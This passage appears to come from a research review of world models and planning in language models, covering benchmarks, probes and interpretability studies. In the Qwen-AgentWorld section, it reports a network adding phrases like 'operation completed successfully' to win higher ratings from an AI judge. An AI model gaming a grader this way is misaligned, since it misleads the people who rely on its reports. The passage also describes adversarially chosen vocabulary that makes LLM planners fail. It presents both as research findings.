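| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes reached its destination 69% of the time. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips would have included at least one detour, which is about the share that failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the trips that included one. The network could find excellent routes without a coherent map, at least when it wasn't forced to leave them. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a network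 that fails after one wrong turn doesn't succeed at the wide range of goals that the theorem requires.

The compression test is very strict, however. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one of two histories, and the network failed if it rejected any step of any continuation after the second history. If each continuation had 50 turns, a network that made independent mistakes on one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the time. The network trained on random wandering scored only 0.50 on this test, but it completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were replaced. I think the detour results are a better guide to whether a map is good enough to use.

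The Othello network trained on random games has an almost perfect model of the board by every measure, so the original claim about Othello-GPT survives the stricter tests. The network trained on championship games also did well on the older tests, but it falls short on the stricter ones. Experts visit only a small fraction of possible positions, and a network can predict their moves without learning what happens in the rest. Varied experience, including bad moves, seems to matter a great deal for learning an accurate world model.

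Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same possibilities as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.18 and 0.23, and the 70-billion-weight version scored 0.25 and 0.57. The best compression score was 0.53, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and their inconsistent answers might come from reasoning mistakes as well as a poor representation of the seating.

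### Does a network apply what it knows to new tasks?

A network might represent the state well for one purpose but fail to use that representation for another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues test for this with an "inductive bias probe". Unlike the probes described so far, it involves fine-tuning the network on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, then checking how the network extrapolates to new inputs.

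On the street with five corners, they would give each corner a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 histories with the correct labels. They would then repeat this with many different labelings and compare the network's predictions for new pairs of histories. Two numbers summarize the results:

- Respecting state: how often the network makes the same prediction for two histories that lead to the same state.
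- Distinguishing state: one minus how often it makes the same prediction for two histories that lead to different states.

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A transformer trained on this kind of five-position world always made legal moves, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory as it reads, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

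On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than the same network without Othello training. It tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves, and training had required it to learn only which moves were legal. But Othello training clearly taught it something about the board. Given a much larger set of examples, the trained network identified which color had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. The information was available to the network, even if the network didn't rely on it first when it had few examples.

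In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of positions. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. In Newton's physics, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

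They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and not on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The formulas probably mean little, since such a search will return something odd for any set of bad predictions. But the result does show that the network learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable notion of force.

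### Were the networks too small, or the data too narrow?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the problem lay largely in how the network received its data. The original experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, nothing about the tokens shows which bins are neighbors, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It had learned this only roughly, since the best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

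Liu and colleagues used the raw coordinates instead and added noise in training to make the network robust to its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network was given. With two, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The network given 100 positions also predicted the planet's path more accurately.

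The second network therefore had a model of its world, but it was closer to Kepler's description of the shapes of orbits than to Newton's explanation of them. An ellipse is sufficient, and perhaps better, for predicting an undisturbed orbit. It is much less useful for working out what would happen if something pushed the planet, which is the sort of problem a planner has to solve. Liu and colleagues did not edit these quantities to see whether the predictions changed, so their evidence only shows what one can read from the network. Their simulations were also simpler than the original ones.

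A broader reply is that nearly all these networks were small and trained on only one type of data. Large language models are trained on physics textbooks, maps and millions of computer programs, so they don't have to rediscover gravity from coordinates. This is a strong reason not to apply the taxi and planet results to them directly. It doesn't apply to the seating puzzles, but the models tested on those are now old.

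Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the planet experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Because the test covered only five solar systems and didn't label the quantity, it is weak evidence about whether the models understood gravity, though it suggests that they didn't readily use it.

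### How language models keep track of changes

To predict what an action will do, a system needs to know the current state and how the action changes it. Tests of state tracking isolate the first requirement by using actions with obvious effects. A typical test lists what is in seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed and moved. The model then has to identify what one box contains.

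Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how models solve these problems. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last word before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts from the text all at once after it reads the question, rather than keeping a running inventory.

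This works less well when objects leave boxes. When the model reads that someone has removed a pill from Box 0, it attaches a sort of "removed" tag to the pill. Probes could also read a more precise tag, specific to the pill in Box 0, from the activations at the box number. But the model relied on the less precise tag for its answer. Erasing that tag at the word "pill" made the model list the pill again, while erasing the more precise tag had no effect.

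Tang and colleagues used this to predict new mistakes. If Box 3 also contains a pill, removing the one from Box 0 should make the model omit both. This happened 56% of the time in CodeLlama-13B and 27% in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. When the text took an object out and later put it into another box, the smaller model left it out 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%. Instructions to remove an object from a box it wasn't in caused errors in 84% of cases for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. The larger model did better on all three tests, though the two differ in more than size.

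Entity tracking may be easier in ordinary stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion weights and exceeds human performance in naturalistic narratives.

The most demanding recent test is StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026). Each problem lists up to 64,000 updates to a set of variables, and the model must give the final values. At the easiest level, the variables never change. At the second, updates overwrite the current values, so the model needs only the last update to each variable. At the third, updates add to the current values, so every update matters. At the hardest, variables swap values, and the model must follow each value from one variable to the next in order.

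Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Smaller open models did worse. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models got about 90% right on overwriting but were at chance on swaps at every length, even in the best of six formats. They did much worse on some updates when these were written as changes to spreadsheet cells than when they were in the format of a familiar benchmark, which would be surprising if the models had a general method for tracking state.

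The transformer architecture may be part of the problem, because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves, assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity, that an idealized transformer can solve problems of any length at the third level but not at the fourth. When the researchers trained networks with 275 million weights directly on these problems, transformers failed to fully learn swaps even at the lengths they were trained on. Networks that update a running memory learned them but made mistakes on much longer lists.

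Writing out intermediate steps can ease this limit, and a few lines of code would solve any of these problems exactly. An agent that can run code may therefore track state far better than its network can alone. Code helps less when the state is spread across emails and conversations and nobody has listed it as variables.

### Predicting how a real environment responds

Tests of state tracking give the model the rules, but an agent at work has to know them already. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests this knowledge more directly. It gives a model the history of an agent's work and the agent's next action, and has the model predict the environment's response, such as the error message that a faulty program will produce. *From Word to World* (2025) sets up text environments in much the same way. This task is close to the definition of a world model used here, because the prediction depends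 on an action.

The benchmark has 2,170 cases from seven areas, including command lines, software projects, web search and Android phones. The correct answers are the real responses agents received. Another language model compares each prediction with the real response and rates the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. File contents and the results of calculations must match exactly, but details nobody could predict, such as timestamps, need only be plausible. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are average ratings, so a score of 58 doesn't mean 58% of the predictions were right.

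| Model | Overall | Software projects | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion weights | 58.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 64.6 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion weights | 56.4 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 54.7 | 64.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6 | 59.1 | 30.2 |
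| Kimi K2.6 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.0 | 59.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 47.7 | 47.6 | 26.0 |

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones. The differences between families are fairly small, and a newer model doesn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored below Opus 4.6. Web search is hard for all of them, but a low score there is weak evidence of a poor world model, because training data from months ago can't include today's search results.

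The Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison. Going from 35 to 397 billion weights raised the score by 7 points. Training the smaller model specifically to predict environments raised it by almost 9, putting it ahead of the larger model, which had not had that training. When the final stage of this training used only command lines, predictions also improved for software projects, web search and other tools. This fits Zhu's suggestion that training through interaction can strengthen whatever model of the world a network gets from text.

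However, the training rewarded the same five qualities that the benchmark scores. The team found the network adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to get higher ratings, and took steps to prevent it. Some of the gain may still come from learning what such a judge rates highly. Separate checks with fixed rules supported the main findings, so I doubt that this explains the whole gain.

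### Readable, used, and good enough to plan in

Researchers can read a good deal about the state of the world from many trained networks, but the taxi experiment is a reason not to conclude too much from this. A probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in a network that would usually fail after a single detour.

There is less evidence about which information the networks use. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changed its moves, but erasing the more precise tag didn't change CodeLlama's answers. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

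The accuracy a world model needs for planning depends on the plan. If each predicted step had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, a 20-step forecast would be entirely right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure would be 82%. An agent that sees the real result of each action can correct its estimate of the state, so it may manage a long task with a model that is reliable for only a few steps. Losing track of the state can still hurt performance. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models won about 11% of games of FLUX, while agents with direct access to the state won about 79%, though those agents had also trained on the game.

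Feedback is least useful when an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because the planner has to predict the result correctly before acting. A network's world model may also be poor in unusual situations, where training data were thin. A planner may therefore do well on routine work with a world model that would predict badly when something unexpected happens.

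## How well do current models plan, and is planning one ability?

Planning takes more than accurate predictions. A person can know exactly what each turn of a Rubik's cube does and still be unable to solve it. To test planning separately from knowledge of the world, researchers usually state all the rules, so the model only has to find the steps.

### A problem with three blocks

A classical planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which hold afterwards. Nothing is hidden or random. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a simple program can check whether a proposed plan works.

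The best-known example is Blocksworld, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes as having four actions. A hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top.

Suppose C is on A, B is on the table beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions. It moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first two actions, which move C, achieve neither part of the goal. Working on one part of the goal at a time can waste actions in either order. If the hand starts by clearing A and stacking it on B, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by stacking B on C, it buries A under both.

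A person could draw all 13 arrangements of three blocks, but ten blocks can form almost 59 million. Programs called classical planners search such spaces, usually with a rule of thumb to estimate how far each state is from the goal.

A language model may have read many solved Blocksworld problems, so it could succeed partly from memory. Obfuscated versions keep the rules and solutions the same but replace the names with nonsense, so "pick up" might become "qzv" and "on the table" might become "mlf". A classical planner does equally well on both versions, but a language model can no longer use the everyday meaning of the words and has to work from the stated rules.

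Nonsense words also make a problem harder to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the terms in Blocksworld problems without changing any solution. The share of a language model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% to 40%, as the model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A low score on an obfuscated problem may therefore reflect trouble with reading, though a high score is still good evidence of planning.

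### From failure to rivaling classical planners

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, states classical planning problems in ordinary language. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes PlanBench's "Mystery Blocksworld" as Blocksworld with the same rules but renamed objects and relations. According to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), early models scored near chance on standard problems and failed completely on obfuscated ones. Some researchers concluded that language models should only propose plans for other programs to check.

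Reasoning models changed this. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one of them, QwQ-32B, did very well on both versions of Blocksworld, though it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery problem.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025, with newer models added later) is the most demanding comparison of language models with classical planners. It uses 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks, but some of these had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

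| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Memory doesn't explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Its written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, despite the random names. But after renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognized. It used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, so this is evidence about planning in written reasoning, not inside the activations.

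Results differed greatly between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the best classical planner solved 31. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and needs very little search, but it can waste many moves. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and classical planners remain far ahead when the task is to find the shortest one. They also typically finish within seconds on one processor.

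Misleading names can be harder for models than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent misleading names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. These names could cut success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy problems and for reasoning models. People would probably also struggle with a rulebook whose words were chosen to confuse them, but a classical planner would not.

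### Why other tests give lower scores

Recent PlanBench scores vary so much that they can't all reflect planning ability. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on the same problems without help from a planner. The table shows the percentage solved.

| PlanBench problems | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 99.2 | 21.3 |
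| Logistics | 96.8 | 49.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0 | 33.3 |
| Obfuscated deceptive logistics | 97.5 | 7.3 |

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers. Regrading the same GPT-5.4 answers moved the scores by up to 10 points, far too little to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no written reasoning, since it averaged 28% on these problems while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged about 77%. When GPT-5.4 translated each problem into a formal language and passed it to a classical planner, it scored between 90% and 100%.

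GPT-5.4 did much better in *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers practical problems such as staff rosters and delivery routes. At its highest reasoning setting it came first of 18 entries, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It met 92% of the individual requirements but got only 63% of whole plans right. Occasional misses on single requirements could explain this gap, without any particular difficulty with whole plans. If a plan had six requirements and the model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each, it would get about 61% of plans right.

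The most discouraging results come from the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 grid with one empty space. Every solvable position is within 31 moves of the goal, and a short search program can solve them all. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 puzzles to four models from 2025 or earlier and didn't let them run code. GPT-5 solved 8% when given only the rules and 30% when also given worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle. When GPT-5 was given error messages, the length of the shortest solution and up to three more attempts, it solved 68%, taking an average of 24 minutes per solved puzzle.

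Schepanowski and Ling also ran a test in which models didn't have to work out which moves were legal. They gave the model the board, a list of legal moves and its previous move, asked for one move, and repeated this up to 50 times. No model solved anything, and GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every trial. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning. However, the model had no record of its intended route, so it had to start afresh at each move. If it found a different valid route each time, it could easily go back and forth. GPT-5's 30% is a fairer measure of what it could do when it wrote out a whole plan.

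Even so, 30% is low for a model that solved 205 of the competition problems. This is probably because repeating a simple pattern works well in some competition domains, while in the 8-puzzle each slide can disturb tiles already in place. Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a maze and can get them permanently stuck, also has few shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban problems.

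Planning gets harder when the agent has to discover its possible actions. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks, such as finding out about a refund, with 1,665 software tools that they could find only by searching. Ten models scored between 0% and 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, and GPT-5.4 scored 52%. GPT-5.4's score fell to 11% when the researchers disabled tools so that only the longest route to the answer still worked.

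In failed runs, the agent had already found a useful tool before 78% of its unhelpful tool calls. Weaker models mostly searched for tools that could use the information they had, and seldom worked backward from the required answer. Models that searched backward more often were more accurate (r = 0.80), but with only ten models, the correlation may just reflect general ability.

### Eight questions about a plan

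These results could reflect one planning ability that some tests require more of than others, or several abilities that the tests combine in different amounts. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which, using ACPBench Hard, a benchmark that has questions about the parts of planning instead of requests for a whole plan. It has 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight types. The table applies each type to the three-block problem. Its last column previews the result, using their names for the two abilities they found.

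| Question | Example answer | Main ability |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | Operational reasoning |
| What does an action change? | After "pick up B", the hand holds B | Operational reasoning |
| Where does this plan first fail? | At "pick up A", because C is on top | Operational reasoning |
| What is a good next action? | Unstack C from A | Some of both |
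| Which steps are unnecessary? | Picking up B and putting it back | Little of either |
| Which fact can never become true? | A is on top of itself | Structural enumeration |
| Which action can never become possible? | Stack A on itself | Structural enumeration |
| What must happen on every route to the goal? | The hand holds C | Structural enumeration |

The models came from three open families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, and the largest had 27 billion weights. Each model answered first without written reasoning, then with it. Most also worked inside a software agent that kept files listing states to explore, states already visited and dead ends.

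### One ability or two?

Huang and colleagues analyzed the answers with item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests. It estimates the ability of each respondent, here a model in one of the three conditions, and the difficulty of each question. With a single ability θ and difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With two abilities, a compensatory model adds them:

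p = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

Here d is the question's overall difficulty, and strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. A non-compensatory model gives each ability its own difficulty and multiplies the chances:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a respondent is 3 points above the difficulty on one ability and 2 points below it on the other. In the compensatory model, the probability of a correct answer is σ(3 − 2), or about 73%. In the non-compensatory model, a correct answer requires both abilities, so the probability is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%.

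The non-compensatory statistical model with two abilities scored best on two standard criteria, the AIC and the BIC, which reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. Huang and colleagues also hid a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. The average error was 0.357 with one ability, 0.325 with two and 0.319 with four, so two abilities gave about 85% of the improvement that four did. This makes sense if an AI model can get a question wrong in two ways, by misjudging a step or by missing what lies further ahead.

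Two details weaken the case for two abilities. The compensatory model uses only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, which is a single number, so it is the one-ability model in another form and could hardly have done much better. A fairer comparison would use a model in which the two abilities' weights vary by question. The BIC result also depends on the sample size, because the BIC penalty grows with it. The published values imply a sample of nine, but the study had about 30 respondents, and with ten or more BIC would favor a single ability. The predictions of hidden answers are better evidence that one ability isn't enough, but they don't show that there are exactly two.

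### Does the second ability really stand still?

Operational reasoning, the ability to judge single actions and their effects, rose much more steeply with model size than structural enumeration, the ability to reason about what is reachable. In a regression, their coefficients on the logarithm of size were 4.34 and 0.07, respectively. Written reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Seven of the eight models that could use the agent's files did no better overall with them than with written reasoning alone.

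Scores on reachability questions still rose. With written reasoning, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model named an unreachable fact correctly 57% of the time, about twice the average for all the models. The statistical model attributes that improvement to operational reasoning, which these questions also require. Models got only 3% of the questions about impossible actions right, so those questions were too hard to show much improvement.

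Huang and colleagues tested their interpretation by giving Qwen3.5 a complete, correct list of the facts that could become true. Its accuracy on unreachable facts rose to 70%, while a partial list lowered it to 37%. When they asked it to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. The model could apparently use such a list better than it could make one. But when asked to name an impossible action, it succeeded only 10% of the time even with a complete list of possible actions, so making the list can't be the only difficulty.

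Another explanation is that structural enumeration partly measures the ability to produce an answer without options to choose from. When the models were given four options, their accuracy on questions about impossible actions rose by more than 60 points. Accuracy rose just as much on questions about which actions are possible now, which require a complete list but no looking ahead.

Probes on the Qwen3.5 models suggest that the networks encode some of the knowledge missing from their answers. When asked whether a proposed answer was valid, the models were right 50% of the time, while a probe trained on their activations was right 66% of the time. The probe was right 88% of the time on questions about the effects of actions, but only about 58% of the time on questions about impossible actions and about what every route must include. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the models use the information.

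All of this evidence comes from small open models and one benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on renamed competition problems is a reason to doubt that the pattern holds for much stronger models, but it isn't a direct test, because a model can stack hundreds of blocks by putting them all on the table first, without working out which states are unreachable. Testing the strongest models on the eight types of question would show whether they are also better at structural enumeration, or whether they succeed mainly by judging each step well and knowing good procedures.

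## Do models plan without writing the plan down?

The highest planning scores come from models that write out their reasoning, but writing ordinary English also seems to require a little latent planning. To write "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun one word early.

### What counts as a latent plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word latently. First, the model must have a representation of the word, and that representation must cause the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned word, which they call backward planning.

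The second condition excludes many cases, including those where a model recalls a fact early without planning anything. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word that leads to the answer.

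Being able to predict a future word from a model's activations is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, though counting takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, where models continued a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced all the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, so the information the probe used mostly didn't determine which animal the model wrote.

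### From "accountant" to "an"

In their main test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word was "a" for 353 of the 458 descriptions and "an" for the other 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Recall of "an", the share of "an" cases in which the model writes "an", is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

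The researchers used transcoders to look inside the models. These extra networks translate part of each layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers can then trace which features raise the activity of which others and map these links in a diagram called a circuit.

In the 14-billion-weight model, the description activates features for "accountant". These activate other features that promote the word "an", which the model then writes. The "accountant" features seem to be the model's ordinary representation of the word, active before the model writes it, rather than features specialized for planning.

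| Qwen-3 size | Recall of "an" | Planning features active in "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | None; always "a" | Few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Intermediate, rising with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Many either way |

The researchers then set the planning features to zero, which made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help. Changing the planning features had little effect on "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article by default.

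The amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These models apparently have much of the circuit, including the links from the noun to the article, but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough or early enough. Hanna and Ameisen call such circuits "nascent".

Intermediate features help the "accountant" features promote "an", so a direct overlap between the two words can't fully explain the effect. When the researchers froze all the other features, leaving only direct effects, the changes did much less. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which the model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1" and not "are 1". The smaller models worked out that the answer was 1 but still wrote "are", while the models with at least 8 billion weights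 got the verb right.

Success at one such task doesn't carry over to all of them. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall of the less common article "la" never passed 60%, and the models had few planning features to intervene on. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases common in the training text, rather than learning one general planning mechanism.

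### Planning a rhyme

A rhyme might require planning a whole line ahead, rather than the one word needed to choose an article. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words in the middle changed along with the rhyme. This result meets both conditions. In a sample of 25 poems, activating features for an unrelated word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

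Qwen-3 models seem to do something simpler. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the typical circuit, the model starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend to the end of the first line, retrieve the sound it has to match, and write a word that rhymes.

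The 14-billion-weight model planned forward. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and amplified those of another rhyme, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines and had the model fill it in while they still pushed it toward the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme had changed in the lines the model wrote under that influence, but it produced the new rhyme no more often in those lines than in its original ones.

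The larger models showed some exceptions. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active a few words early and seemed to produce the whole phrase "in the night". Amplifying such features in plain prose sometimes gave phrases like "had a recurring dream". With the 14-billion-parameter model, only about a tenth of attempts gave a coherent sentence that contained the feature's word and had adapted to it.

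In *What's the plan?*, however, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. Their method, called steering, takes the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracts the average for another sound, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

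The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model guess the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been written to lead to the rhyme, the model should guess a word that rhymes with the first line more often than chance, and every model did.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A small amount of preparation could be enough to beat chance without making a visible difference in Hanna and Ameisen's test. Subject matter might also help a model beat chance. A first line about the night leads naturally to a second line about stars and the moon, which suits "light" whether or not the model planned to use that word. Steering toward lines that end in "night" and "bright" may also carry over some of those lines' subject matter along with their sound.

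### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Another difficulty is that changing the activations at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself. The rhyme would then change even if the model didn't compute it until it reached the rhyming word. The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere in the network.

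*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two places in 14 models. Probes at the line break could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and they generally did better as models grew. Ma and Rui then swapped in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, such as "fear" in place of "fright", and counted how often the couplet switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the last word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
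|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. Up to about the 30th of its 62 layers, the line's last word controlled the rhyme, and after that the line break did. Five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, did nearly all of the copying from the last word to the line break. The other models continued to use the last word, even the 70-billion-weight Llama, which is much larger than Gemma and whose line break also held rhyme information that a probe could read. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and nobody has yet identified what does.

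The comparison used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is far too wide to be noise. Gemma stores the rhyme in advance, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but the swaps tested only whether the rhyme changed, not whether Gemma shapes the rest of the line to fit it.

### Looking ahead in chess

Games offer a cleaner test because the best future moves are known. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

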